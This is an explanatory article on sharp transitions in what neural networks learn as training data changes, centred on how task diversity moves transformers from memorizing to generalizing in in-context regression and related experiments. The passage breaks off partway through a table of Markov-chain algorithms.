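# Sharp transitions in what neural networks learn as training data changes

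## What is a sharp transition along a data axis?

A neural network trained on only a few tasks tends to recall those tasks and fail on others, but the same network trained on many tasks of the same type can solve ones it has not seen. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found this change in networks that solve regression problems by inferring a linear rule from a few data points.

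A data axis is a measurable property of the training data, such as the number of tasks, that an experimenter varies while trying to hold everything else fixed. A threshold is the value on the axis around which the network's behavior changes from one kind to another. The change is called a sharp transition if it happens within a narrow stretch of the axis, and a crossover if it spreads over a wide one. The difference matters for predicting what a network will do with more data, because small experiments give a fair idea of larger ones along a crossover but may give no hint of them below a sharp threshold.

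### Training, memorizing and generalizing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training one requires a training set of examples and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. At each training step, a program computes the loss on a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The experimenter keeps a separate test set out of training to check how the network handles new examples. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs on the same data can end differently if their seeds differ.

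Many experiments on data thresholds use transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or numbers. Its attention layers let the computation at each position use information from earlier positions.

Networks with the same low training loss can perform differently on the test set, because different solutions can fit the same training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the contrast between such solutions precise using urns that each hold balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network receives a series of draws from one urn and has to predict the next ball. Each urn is one task.

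The memorizing solution is to store the proportions of every training urn, work out which urn the draws probably came from, and predict from that urn's proportions. The generalizing solution ignores the training urns and counts how many balls of each type were drawn in the input. If there are *m* types of ball and *k* of the *n* draws were red, it estimates the chance of red as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + *m*). The added terms keep the estimate from being too extreme when there are few draws. With three types and four reds in seven draws, the estimate is 5/10.

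The memorizing solution has lower loss on the training urns, because a few draws are often enough to identify a familiar urn. On a new urn, it predicts as if the draws came from the stored urn that fits them best, so its error remains no matter how many draws follow. A network that generalizes therefore has a higher training loss than one that memorizes, and it is not obvious why training would ever produce one.

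### In-context and in-weights learning

Suppose a network trains on lists that pair symbols with numbers, and a star always goes with 4. After training, an experimenter gives it a list without a star, followed by a star. If the network answers 4, it is using an association stored in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. The experimenter then gives it "spiral 0, anchor 1, spiral", using two symbols that never appeared in training. The network has to get the right answer, 0, from the list itself. This requires in-context learning, which is solving a task from examples in the input without changing the weights.

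Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built their tests this way in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters instead of symbols. To measure in-context learning, they used characters from outside the training set and reassigned the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence. To measure in-weights learning, they kept the training labels and made sure the character to be labeled did not appear earlier in the sequence.

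In Chan's task, in-weights learning corresponds to memorizing and in-context learning to generalizing. This correspondence doesn't hold in the urn game, where the memorizing solution also uses the context to identify the urn before using information stored in the weights. Good use of context is therefore not enough to show that a network can solve new tasks.

### The data axes

"More data" can mean several things. Imagine a network that trains on drawings of colored shapes and answers questions about them.

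The simplest axis is the number of examples, here the number of drawings. Task diversity, the number of distinct tasks, is a separate axis, since a million drawings may all come with the same question ("Which color?") or with a hundred different ones. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by acting and receiving rewards, the counterpart of task diversity is the number of distinct environments, such as levels of a game.

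Coverage is the share of all possible combinations of concepts that appears in the training data. For example, five colors and six shapes make thirty combinations. If the drawings include twelve of them, coverage is 40%. Adding ten thousand more drawings of the same twelve combinations doesn't change the coverage.

The number of training examples of a particular kind and their share of the training set can change independently. For example, 100 falsely labeled drawings make up 1% of a set of 10,000 drawings, but only 0.01% of a set of a million. Whether the count or the share governs the network's behavior is a question for experiment.

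Repetition is another axis. Showing a network the same drawing in ten epochs need not have the same effect as showing it ten different drawings once each.

The last group of axes concerns arrangement and frequency. Burstiness means that an item tends to appear several times close together and then not for a long while, as a name does in a novel or newspaper archive. Skew means that a few items are very common and most are rare. Chan and colleagues point out that natural language has both properties, while standard supervised learning datasets typically have neither.

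### What makes a change sharp

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to distinguish a sharp transition from a crossover, but they have no agreed numerical cutoff. A change may show one kind of evidence without the others.

The simplest test of sharpness is how wide the change is compared with the range of the axis. A score that climbs from near its floor to near its ceiling is a candidate for a sharp transition if the climb takes a doubling of the training set, but not if it takes a thousandfold increase.

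Stronger evidence comes from repeating the experiment at several scales. In physics, a small sample of material changes state over a range of temperatures, and the range shrinks as the sample grows. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, carries this idea over to networks. Near a threshold λ<sub>c</sub>, the ability *A* of a system of size *s* should approximately follow one common curve *F*:

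*A*(λ) ≈ *F*((λ − λ<sub>c</sub>) · *s*<sup>1/ν</sup>)

Here λ is the position on the axis and ν is a constant that the experimenter estimates from the data. The width of the transition then shrinks in proportion to *s*<sup>−1/ν</sup>. If ν is 2, a system a hundred times larger has a transition one-tenth as wide. "Size" can also mean the amount of training data. Raventós and colleagues saw a smooth crossover in their regression networks and inferred that it would become a true jump only as the number of examples per task approached infinity.

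Another sign of a sharp transition is that runs repeated with different random seeds may fall into two groups, one that has the ability and one that lacks it, with few runs in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such groups in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 versions of the model, each with its last attention layer and output layer reset to random weights from a different seed, and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

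In such a case, each run either acquires the format or does not, but the probability of success can rise gradually, as it mostly did when the same researchers trained small transformers of increasing size to add long numbers. A curve from a single seed would then show a sharp jump, at a position that is partly luck, even though the average over seeds would show a slope.

The remaining evidence concerns how the network gets its answers. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a set of random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. They compared the networks' predictions with four reference algorithms, two memorizing and two generalizing, and measured where the attention layers drew their information from. The predictions and internal measurements changed together,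 which is good evidence that the networks had switched algorithms and not just improved their scores. The networks switched abruptly from generalizing by how often each state occurs to generalizing by which state follows which, but the corresponding switch between the two memorizing algorithms was gradual. A change of algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee a sharp transition, even within a single system.

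A new internal structure should also affect more than one ability. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) includes this in its definition of a phase change, by analogy with a crystal, which changes in several properties as it forms. In its experiments on an artificial language, several scores rose suddenly as the amount of data increased, at the points where the model learned the language's grammar and its rules about which words can go together.

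### How a smooth change can look like a jump

The choice of score and the spacing of the measurements can each produce an apparent threshold. In a hypothetical example, a network learns to produce ten-digit answers, and each doubling of the training set adds about ten percentage points to the chance that any one digit is right. Errors in different digits are independent.

| Training examples | Single digits correct | Whole answers correct | Whole answers, two measurements only |
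|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | – |
| 2,000 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 4,000 | 70% | 2.8% | – |
| 8,000 | 80% | 10.7% | – |
| 16,000 | 90% | 34.9% | – |
| 32,000 | 99% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The second column rises gradually. The third column is the second raised to the tenth power, because an answer counts only if all ten digits are right, so it stays close to zero before it rises steeply. In the last column, the experimenter has tried only two sizes of training set. The ability seems absent at one size and present at the other, and its "threshold" could lie anywhere in a sixteenfold range. A small test set can make the change look even more abrupt, because a network whose true score is 0.1% will get none of 100 test questions right about nine times in ten.

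In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about model size, and the same math applies to data. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as a model grows. The probability *p* of getting one token right then rises smoothly, while the probability of getting all *L* tokens right is roughly *p<sup>L</sup>*. They tested this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of language models. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped between model sizes, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smaller models scored above chance.

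Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points on two exam-style benchmarks that remained when continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct choice, replaced accuracy. In the experiment with 80 seeds, Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups at 10% questions when they used the loss instead of the number of right answers. So an all-or-nothing score can create a jump, but it does not explain every jump. A claim of sharpness is weak if it rests only on such a score, or on a few widely spaced points.

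### Three axes that move together

Researchers report sharp transitions along three kinds of axis: training data, training time and model size. One example over training time is grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training set. For model size, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

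An experimenter can seldom move along one axis alone. If the total amount of training is fixed, more tasks mean fewer examples of each. In one experiment, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the total at 1.2 million prompts while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192, so the prompts per task fell from 50,000 to 6,250. An effect of task diversity would then look the same as an effect of having fewer examples per task.

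In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on a few common tasks and a pool of rare ones, with the rare tasks together making up a tenth of the data. As the pool grew to around 150 tasks, the networks changed from recalling tasks to inferring them from the input. When the researchers kept each rare task's share of the data constant, the change did not occur at any pool size they tried, up to 256 tasks. They concluded that the transition is driven by the shrinking amount of data per task, not by the number of tasks. But this control also changed the rare tasks' total share of the data, which had to rise to 40% at 256 tasks.

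The other two axes, training time and model size, also shift the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues varied task diversity and training steps together. With the number of steps fixed, networks switched from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks increased. At intermediate numbers of tasks, longer training returned them to memorizing, so the measured threshold depends on when training stops. Yan and colleagues found that wider networks needed a larger number of rare tasks before they stopped recalling. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the number of examples, in which larger models keep memorizing up to larger training set sizes. A threshold on a data axis therefore depends on the data, the network and the length of training, and separating their effects requires deliberate controls.

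## How many pretraining tasks does a transformer need before it solves new regression tasks?

In the main experiment of Raventós and colleagues, a transformer needed between 16,384 and 32,768 pretraining tasks (2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup>) before it solved new regression tasks. That range holds for one network, one kind of regression problem and one way of defining the threshold. In other experiments, the change came at a few hundred tasks or at several thousand. The regression experiment is still the most closely examined case, because exact formulas exist for the best possible predictors for the training tasks and for all tasks, so the researchers could check which formula a trained network's predictions matched.

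### The experiment

Each task is a hidden vector *w* of eight numbers. To make one training sequence, the researchers picked a task, drew 16 random input vectors *x* and computed a target *y* for each:

*y* = *w*·*x* + *ε*

Here *w*·*x* means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results, and *ε* is random noise with variance 0.25. The transformer receives the pairs in order and predicts each target from its input and the earlier pairs.

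Before training, the researchers drew *M* task vectors from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and kept them fixed. Pretraining used only these *M* tasks, but every sequence had fresh inputs and noise, so the network could memorize tasks but not individual sequences. The main network had eight layers and trained on 256 sequences per step for 500,000 steps, for a total of 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 per task when *M* is 2<sup>14</sup>. The researchers then tested each network on new sequences from its training tasks and from new tasks drawn from the same Gaussian.

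### The two reference predictors

The training loss is the squared prediction error. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the values the target could take, weighted by their probabilities. Since the noise averages to zero, this prediction equals *ŵ*·*x*, where *ŵ* is the average of all possible task vectors, weighted by how probable each one is given the earlier pairs. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

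*p*(*w* | pairs) ∝ *p*(*w*) · exp(−*E*(*w*) / 2σ²)

The prior *p*(*w*) is the probability of a task before any pairs arrive, *E*(*w*) is the sum of *w*'s squared errors on the earlier pairs, and σ² is the noise variance. Different priors lead to different predictors.

Suppose the prior gives each of the *M* training tasks a probability of 1/*M* and all other tasks zero. The average is then

*ŵ* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> exp(−*E*(*w*<sub>i</sub>) / 2σ²) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(−*E*(*w*<sub>i</sub>) / 2σ²)

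The memorizing solution, or memorizing estimator, averages the stored tasks, giving the most weight to those that best fit the prompt. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks.

Now suppose the prior is the Gaussian from which the tasks came, so that *p*(*w*) ∝ exp(−|*w*|² / 2). Bayes' rule then gives

*p*(*w* | pairs) ∝ exp(−[*E*(*w*) + σ²|*w*|²] / 2σ²)

The expression in square brackets is quadratic in *w*, so this is another Gaussian, and its average lies at its peak, where the bracket is smallest. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives

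*ŵ* = (*X*<sup>T</sup>*X* + σ²*I*)<sup>−1</sup> *X*<sup>T</sup>*y*

The rows of *X* are the earlier inputs, *y* lists their targets and *I* is the identity matrix. This formula is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. It is the generalizing solution, with the lowest expected error over all Gaussian tasks.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two estimators differ. Each task is a single slope, and the only training tasks are *w* = 1 and *w* = −1. The first pair in the prompt is *x* = 1, *y* = 0.5. The squared errors of the two tasks are (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25. With σ² = 0.25, their weights are e<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 0.607 and e<sup>−4.5</sup> ≈ 0.011, or 98.2% and 1.8% of the total. The memorizing estimator therefore gives a slope of 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964, while ridge regression gives 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

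Which estimate is better depends on where the pair came from. If the true slope is 1 and the noise happened to be −0.5, which is one standard deviation, the memorizing estimator is almost exactly right. If the pair came from a new task with a slope of 0.5, ridge regression is closer. Suppose that every later pair is the same as the first:

| Pairs in the prompt | Memorizing estimator | Ridge regression |
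|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

As with the urns, only the generalizing solution closes in on the new task, whose slope is 0.5.

### A reversal in the effect of extra data

With up to about 2<sup>6</sup> (64) training tasks, the network's error closely followed that of the memorizing estimator on both training and new tasks. With more tasks, its error moved gradually towards that of ridge regression. The memorizing estimator also approaches ridge regression as *M* grows, because a large sample of task vectors approximates the Gaussian, but the network approached it with far fewer tasks. The network did much better than the memorizing estimator on new tasks and somewhat worse on the training tasks.

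This loss curve is smooth and stretches over many doublings of *M*, so on its own it shows only a crossover. The evidence for a transition comes from an experiment in which Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and added more sequences of each, by doubling the batch size from 256 to 512 and again to 1,024. They measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each estimator. With 2<sup>10</sup> to 2<sup>14</sup> tasks, the extra data moved the predictions away from ridge regression, as one would expect if more practice on the same tasks brings a network closer to the memorizing estimator. From 2<sup>15</sup> tasks on, it moved them towards ridge regression, on training tasks and new tasks alike.

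If more data pushes networks in opposite directions on either side of some number of tasks, the smooth curve must get steeper as the data grows. The researchers therefore expect that, with unlimited data per task, networks would jump from the memorizing estimator below that number to ridge regression above it. They place the threshold where the effect of extra data changes sign. This is an extrapolation, because the runs cover only a fourfold range of data, and a network that moves towards ridge regression now could still move back towards the memorizing estimator with more data.

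### Checks on the transition

The researchers also tested whether the reversal was a side effect of batch size or of stopping too early. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size put the threshold in the same place. Runs with the same total number of sequences also ended with the same behavior at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, so the amount of data mattered, not how the researchers divided it into steps.

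To train for much longer, they used a smaller, four-layer network, whose threshold was near 2<sup>11.5</sup>, or about 2,900 tasks. Training it for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 did not move the threshold.

In the long runs with relatively few tasks, the small network first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. The time it took to get closest grew in proportion to *M*<sup>0.47</sup>, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. This pattern held up to 2<sup>10</sup> tasks, but with more than that, the networks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended. Raventós and colleagues take this sudden break as a sign that the networks learn differently above the threshold and are not just slow to memorize. However, the break comes somewhat below 2<sup>11.5</sup>, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fell to zero by the end of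 every run, which could have stopped a network from changing before it moved away again.

They also tested tasks between two training tasks, made by mixing the two vectors in varying proportions and rescaling the result. With 2<sup>5</sup> training tasks, the main network did as badly as the memorizing estimator at the midpoint, far from either training task. With 2<sup>10</sup> it did better than the memorizing estimator but worse than ridge regression, and with 2<sup>15</sup> it matched ridge regression.

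A network might also do well on new tasks because its memory of thousands of vectors is blurred. To check this, the researchers smoothed the memorizing estimator by replacing each stored task with a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that worked best on new tasks. With 2<sup>13</sup> or more pretraining tasks, the transformer still had a lower error than this estimator, so this kind of blurring doesn't explain its performance.

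The last check compared the networks' weights. If two networks have reached similar solutions, averaging their weights often gives a network that works about as well as either. Averaging a small network trained on a limited set of tasks with one trained on unlimited tasks raised the loss a lot when the limited set had fewer than 2<sup>13</sup> tasks, and only a little when it had more. This fits the idea of two kinds of solution, but the change comes at more tasks than the small network's threshold.

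### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises with the dimension *D* of the task vectors. Raventós and colleagues compared 8, 16 and 32 dimensions using a larger 12-layer network. They lengthened the prompts in proportion to *D* and kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The thresholds were roughly 2<sup>14</sup>, 2<sup>15</sup> and 2<sup>16</sup> tasks, doubling each time *D* doubled. This fits the researchers' description of the threshold as increasing "approximately linearly" with *D*. But they tested only three dimensions and located each threshold only roughly, so the exact relationship is uncertain.

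The increase is small compared with the growth of the space of tasks, whose volume increases exponentially with dimension. A predictor that relied on having a stored task near every possible new one would soon need an impossibly large number of them. With 2<sup>20</sup> training tasks, about a million, the memorizing estimator fell further behind ridge regression as *D* grew, while the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every dimension tested.

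Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights a little at each step, lowers the threshold. The researchers raised its strength over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell with each increase. But stronger weight decay also made networks above the threshold match ridge regression less closely, so a lower threshold does not mean a better predictor. The threshold also seems to depend on the size of the network, given the gap between the four-layer and eight-layer results. It does not depend on the tasks being Gaussian. When the researchers drew the entries of each task vector from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the threshold was again between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup>.

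### Is in-context learning above the threshold Bayesian?

The original study's title describes the result as non-Bayesian because it conflicts with a theory that transformers learn a prior from their pretraining data and apply Bayes' rule to each prompt. If the pretraining data consists of *M* equally common tasks, this theory predicts that the network will match the memorizing estimator for every value of *M*. Networks trained on few tasks do match it, but those trained on more tasks than the threshold come close to ridge regression, even though the memorizing estimator has a lower training loss.

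Wurgaft and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on the choice of prior. Ridge regression is itself a Bayesian estimator, with a prior over all Gaussian tasks. They also apply Bayes' rule one level up, to the choice between the two solutions. For a learner with an initial preference for simple solutions, ridge regression can be the rational choice even at a higher training loss, because a long list of tasks is complicated to store. They expressed this idea as a formula and fitted its three constants to some of their networks' outputs. In regression, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions, and it also worked under training conditions left out of the fit.

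The two positions are largely compatible. The original finding rules out one particular prior, the list of training tasks, and the reply does not defend that prior. It widens the meaning of "Bayesian" to include a network's preference for simplicity. Because the researchers estimated the strength of that preference from the networks themselves, their formula mainly describes how transformers behave and is weaker evidence that any rational learner would do the same.

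Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the factual claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression with more training. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks did get closer to ridge regression over 100,000 steps, but they approached the memorizing estimator faster. The researchers call this relative drift towards memorization a refutation. They expect such networks to eventually turn away from ridge regression, but their runs were too short to test this. The two sets of measurements are compatible, because a network can approach both estimators at once.

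*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) supports the prediction with a simpler learning method. It applies kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and do not build internal features, to the same regression problem. With 16 tasks in five dimensions, the machines first learned the average training task, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the memorizing estimator. Ridge regression is roughly the memorizing estimator without its more complex terms, and a kernel machine learns the simple terms first. The machine therefore generalizes because it underfits, and it stops generalizing once it has enough data. It is unresolved whether a transformer above its threshold would also eventually memorize, since the fourfold extension of training showed no sign of this but could not rule it out.

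### Earlier and later experiments

A threshold in the number of tasks had already appeared in image classification. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the labels differently for each task. A transformer received labeled images from one task and had to label the next image.

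When trained on few tasks, the network labeled images from those tasks correctly from the start, and the examples in the prompt didn't improve its accuracy. With more training tasks, the examples helped, but only on tasks it had trained on. The network needed at least 2<sup>13</sup> (8,192) training tasks before it could learn new ones from the prompt. It could then also learn to classify pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits.

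Kirsch and colleagues found direct evidence of a sharp transition when they repeated the training with 32 seeds for each number of tasks. Near 6,000 tasks, almost every run either memorized or generalized, with few in between, and with larger numbers every run generalized. The change was much smoother when they trained on the clothing pictures instead. Networks with too many tasks for their batch size learned neither solution within 50,000 steps. There was no formula for the best predictor on the digits, so only the regression experiment could show that a network departs from the optimum for its training tasks.

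Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) later found the same two kinds of behavior at different numbers of tasks in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They used a two-layer transformer, eight-dimensional tasks and half the noise variance of the original experiment. Their fully trained networks resembled the memorizing estimator with up to 128 tasks and ridge regression with 362 or more, while networks with 182 and 256 tasks fell in between. These numbers are far below 2<sup>14</sup>, partly because the threshold is defined differently. Carroll and colleagues sorted finished networks by the estimator they resembled, while 2<sup>14</sup> is the point where the effect of extra data changes direction. In the original experiment, the networks had already begun to diverge from the memorizing estimator beyond 64 tasks.

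Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved toward ridge regression and then away from it, which Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge. Their theory, which balances a solution's loss against its complexity, implies that every network should eventually move away from ridge regression. Networks above the threshold did not, and the researchers could not determine whether this was due to limited capacity, too little training or something else. In transformers trained on random processes instead of regression, Gibson and colleagues found that whether a network memorizes depends on both the number of tasks and the capacity of its internal summary of the task.

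### Diversity as more than a count

The diversity of a set of tasks depends on how much they differ as well as how many there are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how far apart the tasks were. Each task was a ten-dimensional vector of length 1, and so a point on a sphere. They trained the network only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed direction, which form a cap on the sphere. At 180° the cap covers the whole sphere. They drew a new task for each sequence, so the number of tasks did not limit the network.

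With caps smaller than about 120°, networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it, though caps of 45° or more already gave some ability outside. At about 120° and above, they did equally well everywhere, even on tasks pointing in the opposite direction. Noise in the targets moved the change to about 135°. The researchers tested angles 15° apart, so the change could be nearly 15° wide or narrower. A Bayesian estimator with the cap as its prior gives zero probability to tasks outside the cap, so networks that did well there also departed from the optimum for their training data.

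Unlike the threshold in the number of tasks, the 120° angle did not change with dimension. It was about the same in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere, as in ten, where it covers about 94%. The share of possible tasks that the training data covers therefore probably does not determine the angle. The angle did not change with the number of layers either.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of tasks and the cap size across 480 networks, using 4 to 2,048 tasks and 12 cap sizes. Some networks failed on all new tasks, some solved new tasks only inside the cap, and some solved them everywhere. The number of tasks a network needed to solve new tasks everywhere depended on how widely its pretraining tasks were spread.

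Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, define diversity by subspaces, which are sets of directions such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Their training tasks come from several groups, each with its own subspace, and the subspaces share some directions. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on these groups can solve any task that combines the training directions, including combinations with zero probability in training. When a task has components outside those directions, the transformer's error depends on the angle between the new subspace and the training subspaces. Standard transformers behaved similarly in experiments.

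This rule cannot fully explain the spherical cap results. Even a narrow cap contains vectors that together span the whole space, yet networks trained on narrow caps failed outside them. Training on vectors that span the space may be necessary, but it was not enough in those experiments.

Turnbull and Simon suggest another replacement for the number of tasks. In their theory, memorization depends on how the set of training tasks differs from a Gaussian in ways other than its average and spread. They tested this on transformers by removing those differences while keeping the number of tasks fixed, and the networks took much longer to memorize. They conclude that memorization depends on how Gaussian the tasks are, not how many there are. In the original experiment the two changed together, because a larger random sample from a Gaussian resembles one more closely.

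## Is the task-diversity threshold set by memory limits or by learning speed?

Networks trained on enough tasks learn a general rule, even though memorizing the tasks would give a lower training loss. One explanation is a capacity limit. A network can store only so much information in its weights, so beyond some number of tasks it can't memorize them all, and a compact general rule gives the lowest loss it can reach. The other explanation is a kinetic competition between the memorizing and generalizing parts of the network, in which the outcome depends on which part develops first. Adding tasks slows memorization but leaves the time needed to learn the general rule about the same. With enough tasks, the network learns the general rule first, which removes most of the error that would have driven memorization.

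If capacity sets the threshold, making one part of the network learn faster or slower should not move it, and a network trained on more tasks than the threshold will never memorize them, however long it trains. If speed sets the threshold, changing the learning speed of either part should move it, and a network trained on more tasks than the threshold may still memorize them later. Experiments suggest that the same network can have two thresholds, one set by capacity and the other by speed.

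### A race in a one-layer transformer

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) analyzed the race mathematically for a simple labeling task in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. They drew *K* random items, each a vector of 63 numbers, and gave each one a random label of +1 or −1. Each item-label pair counts as a task, so *K* measures task diversity. A training sequence contained 100 of these pairs, followed by a copy of one of its items without the label. The network could supply the missing label from memory, or by finding the matching item in the sequence and copying its label.

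The network had one attention layer followed by a small feedforward network, which has no direct access to the rest of the sequence. The trained network's behavior changed sharply as *K* increased. When *K* was well below 10,000, it could label its training items from memory but failed on new items. When *K* was well above 10,000, it labeled new items correctly from the sequence but had not memorized the training labels.

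To explain it, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model with a separate part for each ability. The feedforward part receives only the final item, so it can only memorize. The attention part can only match and copy. Its behavior depends on two numbers, *β*, which controls how strongly attention concentrates on the matching item, and *w*, which controls how much that item's label counts. Each part produces a score, positive for +1 and negative for −1. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability.

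Although the scores simply add, the parts compete because they learn from the same error. Let *c* be the average probability that the memorizing part, on its own, gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls as that part memorizes. Early in training, *w* and *β* grow at approximately these rates, where *N* is the number of pairs in a sequence:

d*w*/d*t* = (*c*/*N*) · e<sup>*β*</sup>

d*β*/d*t* = (*c*/*N*) · *w* · e<sup>*β*</sup>

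Both rates are proportional to *c*, so memorization slows the in-context part. At this stage the in-context part has almost no effect on memorization, because its contribution to the loss stays tiny until it suddenly grows.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives d*w*/d*β* = 1/*w*. If *w* starts at zero and *β* at *β*<sub>0</sub>, it follows that *w* = √(2(*β* − *β*<sub>0</sub>)). Substituting this into the second equation and integrating until *β* is very large gives the condition for acquiring in-context learning:

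2∫*c* d*t* = *N* · √(2π) · e<sup>−*β*<sub>0</sub></sup>

If the memorizing part learned nothing, *c* would stay at 1/2 and the left side would equal the elapsed training time. The right side is therefore the time that the in-context part needs without competition, *t*<sub>ICL</sub>. As the memorizing part improves, the left side grows more and more slowly and may level off at a limit, *I<sub>K</sub>*. Nguyen and Reddy interpret this limit as the time it takes to memorize *K* pairs. The network acquires in-context learning if

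*t*<sub>ICL</sub> < *I<sub>K</sub>*

A capacity limit is a special case of this condition. If the memorizing part cannot store all *K* pairs, *c* never reaches zero, the left side grows without limit and the network always acquires in-context learning eventually. To test this, the researchers trained the feedforward part alone on 500 to 50,000 pairs. Its error fell fast enough to make *I<sub>K</sub>* finite over the whole range, which extends well past the threshold, so limited capacity does not explain the threshold in this network. *I<sub>K</sub>* grew in proportion to *K<sup>ν</sup>*, with *ν* about 0.7, so ten times as many pairs took about five times as long to memorize.

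At the threshold *K*\*, the two times are equal. Since *t*<sub>ICL</sub> is proportional to *N* and *I<sub>K</sub>* is proportional to *K<sup>ν</sup>*,

(*K*\*)<sup>*ν*</sup> ∝ *N*, and so *K*\* ∝ *N*<sup>1/*ν*</sup>

With *ν* at 0.7, doubling the sequence length should multiply the threshold by 2<sup>1/*ν*</sup>, or about 2.7.

### Testing the race

Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 when they trained the original transformer on sequences of different lengths. This is strong evidence for the race, because they had measured *ν* in separate runs without an attention layer. There is also no obvious reason why a capacity limit would make the threshold depend on sequence length. However, they obtained *ν* = 0.7 only by measurement and knew of no theory that would predict it.

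The equations also explain why different seeds lead to different outcomes near the threshold. The time *t*<sub>ICL</sub> depends exponentially on *β*<sub>0</sub>, which is random, so some networks need much longer than others. The left side of the condition rises quickly and then flattens out, so a network usually meets the condition early if it needs less than the final value, and otherwise never meets it. Nguyen and Reddy trained the transformer with about 250 seeds near the threshold, at *K* = 9,666. Most runs either acquired in-context learning early or did not acquire it within about 450,000 steps.

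Another test changed only the balance of labels. When labels are random, a sequence usually has slightly more of one label than the other, and the correct answer is slightly more likely to be the more common one. This weak clue pushes *w* toward in-context learning. When the researchers put exactly 50 of each label in every sequence, the clue disappeared, the threshold rose greatly and many more runs failed to acquire in-context learning. The memorizing part had the same capacity and the same number of pairs to store as before, so capacity can't account for the shift.

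Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity limits set the threshold in other settings. Their task separates memorizing from generalizing unusually cleanly, and larger networks may contain many interacting parts.

### Four algorithms for Markov chains

The random processes that Gibson and colleagues used are Markov chains, each defined by a table of transition probabilities from one state to the next. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten states each. The network had to predict each next state, and each chain was a task. Depending on the number of chains and the length of training, the networks behaved like one of four algorithms:

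| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **Memorizing** | Finds training chains with similar state frequencies and predicts from their stored tables | Finds training chains with similar transitions and predicts from their stored tables |
| **Generalizing** | Predicts each state as often as it has occurred in the sequence | Predicts whatever has usually followed the current state in the sequence |

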